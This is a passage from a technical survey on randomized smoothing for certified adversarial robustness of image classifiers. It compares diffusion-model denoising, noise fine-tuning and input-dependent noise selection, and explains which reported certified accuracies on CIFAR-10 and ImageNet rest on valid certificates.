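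The stability objective requires gradients through f, which are unavailable when the classifier can only be queried (the black-box case), so Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser with other, publicly available networks in place of the classifier. They certified image classification services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai this way.

| Certified accuracy | No denoiser | Denoiser, black-box | Denoiser, full access | Gaussian training |
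|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, r = 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| ImageNet, r = 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, r = 0.25 | 7% | 45% | 56% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, r = 0.5 | 3% | 20% | 41% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, r = 1.0 | 0% | 13% | 19% | 21% |

With full access to the classifier on CIFAR-10, the denoiser recovers nearly all the certified accuracy that Gaussian training provides, but a large gap remains on ImageNet. With black-box access, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at r = 1.0 is barely above the 10% that a constant classifier would achieve.

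### Diffusion models as denoisers

Diffusion models closed that gap by providing better denoisers. They learn to recover images from Gaussian noise at many strengths, which is almost exactly what denoised smoothing requires. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier and reached 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at r = 0.5, without training either further.

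The two kinds of noise need matching first. At step t, a diffusion model expects an image of the form

√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · (standard Gaussian noise),

where α_t falls as t rises. Smoothing produces x plus noise of standard deviation σ. Multiplying this by √α_t gives the right form if

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

The defender finds the step that satisfies this equation, rescales the noisy image and runs the denoiser. Diffusion models usually take pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles every distance. A σ of 0.5 therefore becomes 1.0, which corresponds to α_t = 0.5.

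Carlini and colleagues run the denoising step once per noisy copy, instead of the hundreds of times needed to generate an image. The single step gives a blurry but mostly faithful image. The usual repeated process adds fresh noise each time, and the model fills in sharp details that may belong to another class. A more advanced sampler that adds no fresh noise did better than the single step. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, it raised one classifier's accuracy on noisy images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy.

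Training on many noise levels also improves the denoiser. At σ = 0.5, a CIFAR-10 classifier correctly classified 60.1% of denoised images when the denoiser had trained only on that level, and 72.3% when it had trained on the full range. For Gaussian-trained classifiers, by contrast, the usual advice is to match the training noise to σ.

The method still needs a denoiser trained with noise, but anyone can reuse that denoiser. The method also slows certification. The CIFAR-10 pipeline processes 825 images per second on an A100 graphics card, so 100,000 noisy copies of one image take about two minutes.

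The classifier behind the original CIFAR-10 result had also trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which explains part of its accuracy. It reached 63.0% certified accuracy at r = 0.5, while a network trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7%. Fine-tuning the CIFAR-10 network on denoised images raised this to 63.8%, so the extra data isn't essential if the network can be fine-tuned.

### The highest certified accuracies

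Even a good denoiser makes errors, and the classifier must be robust to them. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia et al., 2025) shows that the denoised image equals the clean image plus σ times the error in the diffusion model's noise estimate, with σ measured on the diffusion model's scale. The same estimation error therefore distorts the image more at higher noise levels.

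One method fine-tunes the classifier on the errors that most increase its loss. For each training image, it draws a noise vector, shifts it in the direction that raises the classifier's loss after denoising, and trains the classifier on the resulting image. This resembles SmoothAdv, except that the attack changes the noise and is computed through the denoiser.

The table shows ImageNet results, taking the best noise level at each radius.

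| Pipeline | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, no fine-tuning | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Same method, rerun by Sun and colleagues | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 24.0% | not given |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, no fine-tuning | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 13% |
| Fine-tuning on random noise | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful noise | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

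The last row has the highest ImageNet figures among the valid certificates discussed here, but Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images. With that sample, an accuracy of 64% has a 95% margin of error of about ±9 points. At r = 1.5, the model fine-tuned on harmful noise is certified on seven more images than the one fine-tuned on random noise. It does better at every radius, which makes the gain more credible than any single comparison would.

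The r = 0.5 figure is lower in the rerun for *Dual Randomized Smoothing* because Sun and colleagues did not use σ = 0.25, the best noise level at that radius. The original pipeline certified 67.8% at σ = 0.5, so the difference at that noise level is about three points.

All these pipelines used 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of the usual 100,000, which lowers the radius cap from 3.81σ to 3.20σ. Certifying r = 3.0 at σ = 1.0 requires f to misclassify at most three of the 10,000 copies, or 0.03%, compared with about 0.1% when using 100,000 copies. Carlini and colleagues suggest that invented detail explains their weak results at large radii, but the smaller sample must account for some of the drop.

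On CIFAR-10, the best method depends on the radius. The fine-tuned vision transformer of Carlini and colleagues certifies 79.3% at r = 0.25 and 65.5% at r = 0.5. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 54.6% at r = 0.75 and 46.6% at r = 1.0, using a ResNet-110 and 500 test images. Gaussian training with the same architecture reaches about 32% and 22% at those radii.

### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

A 2026 method reports far higher CIFAR-10 figures for a network that has neither noise training nor a denoiser. Lin and colleagues, in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report 81.1% certified accuracy at r = 0.5 and 75.2% at r = 1.0, with σ = 0.5. Their method also takes 0.7 seconds per image instead of 9.8, because it replaces the 100,000 noisy runs of the network with a calculation:

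1. Run the network once on the clean image, and compute how its internal features change with small changes to each pixel.
2. Assume that the features keep changing at this constant rate under the smoothing noise. The class scores then approximately follow a Gaussian distribution, whose spread also includes some uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
3. Convert this into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities, with a formula called the Laplace bridge.
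4. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the predicted class has the highest probability.
5. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound from this count and insert it into σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The statistics in step 5 are sound, but they bound the wrong quantity. The theorem requires a lower bound on the share of real noisy copies that f assigns to the top class, whereas steps 4 and 5 give a lower bound on the corresponding share under the Dirichlet approximation. If the approximation is too optimistic, drawing more samples makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

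Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the Laplace bridge, but it doesn't fix the certificate. The bound applies when the class scores vary little, it contains a constant that they do not calculate for real networks, and the certified radius does not account for the error. The bound also assumes the Gaussian distribution from step 2, so it does not cover any error from assuming a constant rate of change. Lin and colleagues justify that assumption for small perturbations, but noise at σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28 on CIFAR-10.

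The error is large in Lin and colleagues' own comparison. A radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.5 requires f to classify more than 97.7% of noisy copies correctly. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing assigns such a radius to 75.2% of test images. When they ran ordinary smoothing, which counts the votes directly, on a network trained without noise, no images reached that radius, and only 8.4% were certifiable even at r = 0.

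Noisy accuracy leads to the same conclusion. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Nandy and colleagues tested correctly classified 10.6% of noisy images at σ = 0.5, so smoothing it could certify at most 11% of images at r = 1.0. A network would need a noisy accuracy of at least 73% to certify 75.2% at the same σ and r.

With Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, certified accuracy falls slightly when the network is trained with Gaussian noise, which is also suspicious. This training greatly increases the share of noisy copies that f classifies correctly, so a good estimate of that share should increase too. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to class scores that fit the approximation less well.

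The figures for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing are therefore estimates under a local model of the network, and they don't belong in a ranking of certified accuracies. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on networks with deterministic certificates, CERTIFY's usual error rate of 0.1% per image is already too high for security-critical uses, and Laplace-Bridged Smoothing has no known limit on its error rate. Attacking its predictions within the radii it assigns would test the certificates directly, but Lin and colleagues evaluate only certified accuracy and running time, which can't reveal a false certificate.

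## Choosing the noise level separately for each input

Giving each image its own noise level σ raises the reported certified accuracy at most radii, but the usual certificate does not hold when σ depends on the input. Researchers have built versions with valid certificates, and so far these have brought little or no improvement over the best fixed σ for a given radius.

### Why one noise level suits some images badly

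Two images can need different noise levels, so that any single σ gives one of them a smaller certified radius than it could get. Suppose one image lies 2.0 from a flat decision boundary. Its true radius is 2.0 at every σ, but CERTIFY can return at most 0.95 at σ = 0.25, compared with about 1.97 at σ = 1.0. Another image might get 95% correct votes at σ = 0.25, which gives a radius of 0.41, but only 45% at σ = 1.0, where CERTIFY abstains.

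Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues searched for the σ that gives each image its largest certified radius (*Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, 2020). They found σ = 0.368 for one image that would normally get 0.5, and 0.423 for another that would normally get 0.25.

High noise also makes CERTIFY abstain on many images because the vote is too close. In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) counted abstentions and misclassifications separately for the Gaussian-trained CIFAR-10 models. At σ = 1.0, CERTIFY abstained on 29% of images and returned the wrong class for 24%. At σ = 0.12 it abstained on only 4%, so less noise would probably turn some of the abstentions into correct predictions.

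### Auto-Noise

*Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* introduces a simple way to choose σ for each image, called Auto-Noise:

1. Run CERTIFY with only 1,000 noisy copies at each of eight noise levels: 0.12, 0.25, 0.37, 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.87 and 1.0.
2. Keep the σ with the largest estimated radius.
3. Run CERTIFY at that σ with 100,000 new copies and report the result.

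The search adds 8,000 runs of the network to the usual 100,000. Nandy and colleagues report these CIFAR-10 results, where "adapted" means the network uses re-estimated normalization statistics.

| Base classifier | σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.5 | 62.1% | 40.4% | 20.8% | 7.7% | 0 | 0.494 |
| Gaussian training | Auto-Noise | 79.5% | 60.2% | 36.0% | 15.1% | 7.0% | 0.821 |
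| SmoothAdv, ε = 2.0 | 0.5 | 57.6% | 47.7% | 37.6% | 27.5% | 0 | 0.733 |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 2.0 | Auto-Noise | 61.3% | 52.5% | 43.5% | 33.2% | 21.9% | 0.965 |
| ℓ2 adversarial, 3.0, adapted | 0.5 | 53.8% | 45.6% | 37.4% | 28.8% | 0 | 0.721 |
| ℓ2 adversarial, 3.0, adapted | Auto-Noise | 62.0% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 34.5% | 24.7% | 1.102 |

More than half of the last network's gain in average certified radius (ACR) comes from radii above 2.0, which no model can certify at σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, Auto-Noise raises the adapted ℓ2 network's ACR from 0.711 to 1.148, but the Gaussian-trained network's ACR only from 0.811 to 0.880.

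The small samples in step 1 favor high noise levels, because they lower the radius cap to 2.46σ. Suppose f classifies every noisy copy of an image correctly at σ = 0.25 and 93% of them at σ = 0.5. With 1,000 copies, the estimated radius is 0.62 at σ = 0.25 and 0.64 at σ = 0.5, so Auto-Noise keeps σ = 0.5. The full run then returns a radius of 0.73, although it would have returned 0.95 at σ = 0.25.

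### Why the certificate does not hold

The theorem compares an image x with an altered image x + δ under the same noise level. Auto-Noise breaks this condition as follows:

1. The system selects a noise level for x, say σ = 1.0, and CERTIFY returns a radius R. This proves that the classifier smoothed at σ = 1.0 gives the same answer everywhere within R of x.
2. An attacker submits x + δ, with δ shorter than R.
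3. The system has no access to x, so it selects a noise level for x + δ, and may arrive at σ = 0.25.
4. The answer now comes from the classifier smoothed at σ = 0.25. The certificate from step 1 does not apply to that classifier.

A one-dimensional example shows the failure with exact probabilities. Let f return "cat" for inputs between −1 and 1 and "dog" for all others, and let the system use whichever of σ = 0.25 and σ = 2 gives the larger radius.

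| Input | Smoothed at σ = 0.25 | Smoothed at σ = 2 | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | cat, 94.5% of votes, radius 0.40 | dog, 63.3% of votes, radius 0.68 | dog, radius 0.68 |
| 0 | cat, 99.99% of votes, radius 0.96 | dog, 61.7% of votes, radius 0.60 | cat, radius 0.96 |

The two inputs are 0.6 apart, so each lies within the other's certified radius, yet the system classifies them differently. Both certificates are therefore false for the system as a whole, although each is true for the classifier with its own fixed σ. The classifier smoothed at σ = 2 returns "dog" for both inputs, and the one smoothed at σ = 0.25 returns "cat" for both.

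More sampling cannot fix this, because the example has no sampling error. Running CERTIFY at all eight noise levels and reporting the largest radius would create a separate, statistical problem. Each run has a 0.1% chance of error, so the chance that at least one is wrong could reach 0.8%. Auto-Noise avoids the statistical problem by drawing new copies after it has fixed σ.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) also warns that input-dependent noise may make certificates unsound, because the predictions for x and x + δ must come from the same smoothed classifier.

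### Storing earlier answers

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their method, which adjusts σ by gradient ascent on the estimated radius. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with Gaussian noise, the method raised the best certified accuracy at r = 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8%, and ACR from 0.591 to 0.784.

They address this by storing every image the system has processed, with its class and certified region. If a new image falls inside a stored region, the system returns the stored class, even if the smoothed classifier predicts a different one. If the new image lies outside all stored regions but its own region overlaps one with a different class, the system shrinks the new region. In their experiments, no regions with different classes overlapped, so the stored regions changed no results.

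A lack of overlap between the certified regions of test images is weak evidence of robustness to attacks, because test images lie far apart while an attacker can pick any nearby point. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that one could give each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images a radius of 4 or 5 without any overlap. Meaningless certificates with radii that large would pass the overlap check and look better than any real ones.

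The memory also makes answers depend on the order in which images arrive. If the attacked image comes before the original, the memory holds no region around the original and offers no protection. Two devices running the same network could classify the same image differently unless they shared their memories. The guarantee therefore covers one sequence of queries to one system, whereas an ordinary certificate holds for every copy of the classifier at any time.

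### How quickly the noise level can change

Súkeník and colleagues asked whether votes at x could certify the prediction at x + δ when the two inputs have different noise levels. In this case, the worst-case classifier's boundary is a sphere rather than a hyperplane. The classifier assigns the wrong class to points inside the sphere if σ is smaller at x + δ than at x, and to points outside it if σ is larger.

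In high dimensions, even small changes in σ are a problem. At σ = 0.5, noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 27.7, with a standard deviation of only about 0.35. Lowering σ by 5% shortens the noise by 1.4, or about four standard deviations. For the same image, a base classifier could therefore return one class for nearly all noise at σ = 0.5 and another for nearly all noise at σ = 0.475.

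Súkeník and colleagues calculated how far the noise level σ can fall before certification becomes impossible. The table gives the smallest allowable ratio of σ at x + δ to σ at x.

| p_A at x | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 0.953 | 0.994 |
| 0.99993 | 0.945 | 0.993 |

Even a ratio above these limits may not be enough, because the limits ignore the distance between the two inputs. The two closest levels in Auto-Noise, 0.67 and 0.75, have a ratio of 0.89, so votes at one level can never certify a neighbor that is assigned the other. A real network's prediction may not change at such a neighbor, but the votes are not enough to rule it out.

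They also prove that, for a given σ and p_A at x, a certificate of this kind cannot exceed the usual radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The radii Auto-Noise reports are therefore upper limits on the radii that could be certified from votes at the selected σ.

Their own valid method lets σ vary slowly:

σ(x) = σ_b exp(r(d(x) − m)).

Here σ_b is a base noise level, d(x) is the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images, and m is a constant that centers the scale. The rate r (not a radius here) limits how fast σ can change. At r = 0.01, moving the image by 1.0 changes σ by at most about 1%. The certificate assumes the worst possible noise levels at each distance. Isolated images get more noise, on the reasoning that they usually lie farther from a decision boundary.

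With base noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, the method certified more images than a constant σ, mainly by making the sudden drop at the radius cap less steep. At 0.5 it generally did worse. Neither accuracy at r = 0 nor the differences between classes changed significantly. Numerical problems prevented its use on ImageNet. A survey, *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), likewise reports no notable improvement over constant noise.

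### Certifying the choice of noise level

Sun and colleagues' *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (December 2025) lets σ differ greatly between images but requires it to stay constant around each one. They prove that the usual certificate remains valid within the region where σ is constant, and they formalized the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

In the one-dimensional example, the selected σ changes at an input of about 0.37. The valid radii are the distances to that point, which are 0.23 for the input at 0.6 and 0.37 for the input at 0, instead of 0.68 and 0.96.

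For images, nobody can easily find where the choice switches, so Sun and colleagues certify it with a second smoothed network:

1. A network called the variance estimator treats the candidate noise levels as classes. Smoothing it at a fixed σ of 1.0 gives a choice of noise level and a radius within which that choice cannot change.
2. CERTIFY smooths the image classifier at the chosen level and returns a class and a radius.
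3. The system reports the class with the smaller of the two radii.

Each of the two certifications gets half of the permitted error rate. This barely reduces the certified radius, which falls from 2.2900 to 2.2877 in one of the paper's examples.

Sun and colleagues say that their proof technique avoids the limits found by Súkeník and colleagues. The two results are compatible, however, because the worst-case analysis of Súkeník and colleagues also reduces to the usual flat boundary when both inputs have the same σ. The extra freedom comes from keeping σ constant around each image.

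To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues measure each training image's radius at every candidate noise level, using 100 noisy copies. The training target gives more weight to levels with larger radii, so choosing a near-best level raises the loss only slightly. A consistency penalty makes the estimator's choice more stable under noise.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results with 10,000 noisy copies per image. All the methods listed use diffusion models to remove noise. Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin, gives each image the largest noise level at which it can be certified.

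| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.25 | r = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| Dual smoothing, same classifier | 68.3% | 41.3% | 29.0% | 12.7% | 4.7% |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

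At every radius in the table, some fixed σ gives higher certified accuracy than dual smoothing with the same classifier. Fine-tuning changes this only at r = 1.75, where every method certifies less than the 10% that a constant classifier would achieve. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned version certifies 60.6% at r = 0.5, compared with 64.4% for the original classifier at a fixed σ of 0.5. At r = 2.0, it certifies 17.0%, compared with 24.0% for the original at a fixed σ of 1.0.

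Dual smoothing lets one system cover a wide range of radii. Without fine-tuning, it is 20 points more accurate at r = 0 than the fixed σ = 1.0 model and can still certify radii too large for the fixed σ = 0.5 model. This is useful if the size of future attacks is unknown, but a fixed σ does better if the target radius is known in advance.

Adding candidate noise levels can lower certified accuracy. Without fine-tuning, removing σ = 1.0 from the candidates raised certified accuracy at r = 0.5 from 41.3% to 48.4%, while adding σ = 0.75 lowered it to 35.0%, probably because the estimator's choice is less stable when there are more candidates.

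Certification takes 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing. Training for CIFAR-10 takes about 20 hours on one graphics card. For ImageNet, measuring the radii of the training images alone took 42 hours on 128 cards.

The method also allows a different classifier at each noise level, and the estimator selects one of them for each image. A system can therefore combine networks that specialize in small or large radii without retraining them.

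### When an attacker targets the selector

Hase's variational smoothing uses a neural network to select σ from a continuous range. An attacker can alter the image to make this selector return a poor noise level. On CIFAR-10, the system did well against attacks on the classifier alone, but its accuracy dropped sharply when attacks also targeted the selector. Input-dependent noise can therefore create a practical weakness as well as a gap in the proof.

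Hase protects the selector by running it on many noisy copies of the input and taking the median output. A theorem on median smoothing guarantees that if a perturbation is no longer than the standard deviation of the selector's noise, the new median lies between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the outputs for the original input. Hase also clips the output to a fixed range, such as 0.16 to 0.24 for one classifier trained at σ = 0.25.

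A valid certificate can cover every noise level that an attacker could make the selector choose. If the classifier returns the same class for x at all of these levels, the smallest of their radii is safe, capped at the perturbation size assumed for the selector. σ does not have to stay constant, because CERTIFY measures the votes at each possible level. Auto-Noise could apply the same rule to its eight levels, but the resulting radius would never exceed the radius from using any one of them alone.

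Hase tests only three of the infinitely many levels in the range: the lower limit, the median and the upper limit. Between 0.16 and 0.24, these three are too far apart for the bounds in Súkeník and colleagues' theory to guarantee the results at the levels in between. The reported radii are therefore approximations.

Variational smoothing certified more images than a fixed σ when the selector, which chooses σ for each input, was not attacked. When the certificate had to cover attacks on the selector, certified accuracy was close to the baselines for small perturbations and below them for larger ones, though clipping reduced this loss of accuracy.

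### Which figures can be compared

| Source of per-input figures | Comparable with fixed-σ certified accuracy? |
|---|---|
| Nandy and colleagues, Auto-Noise | No. The radii ignore changes in σ around the image. |
| Alfarra and colleagues | No. The guarantee depends on stored images and their order. |
| Súkeník and colleagues | Yes. The certificate allows for every possible change in σ. |
| Sun and colleagues, dual smoothing | Yes, with the same classifier and number of noisy copies. |
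| Hase, no attack on the selector | No. An attacker could change σ. |
| Hase, attack on the selector | Only roughly, because the test covers three noise levels. |

This changes the ranking of the adversarially trained networks. Nandy and colleagues present the ACR of 1.102 as the best CIFAR-10 result, well above SmoothAdv's 0.733 at σ = 0.5. The valid figure for the adapted network at that σ is 0.721, slightly below both SmoothAdv and consistency training.
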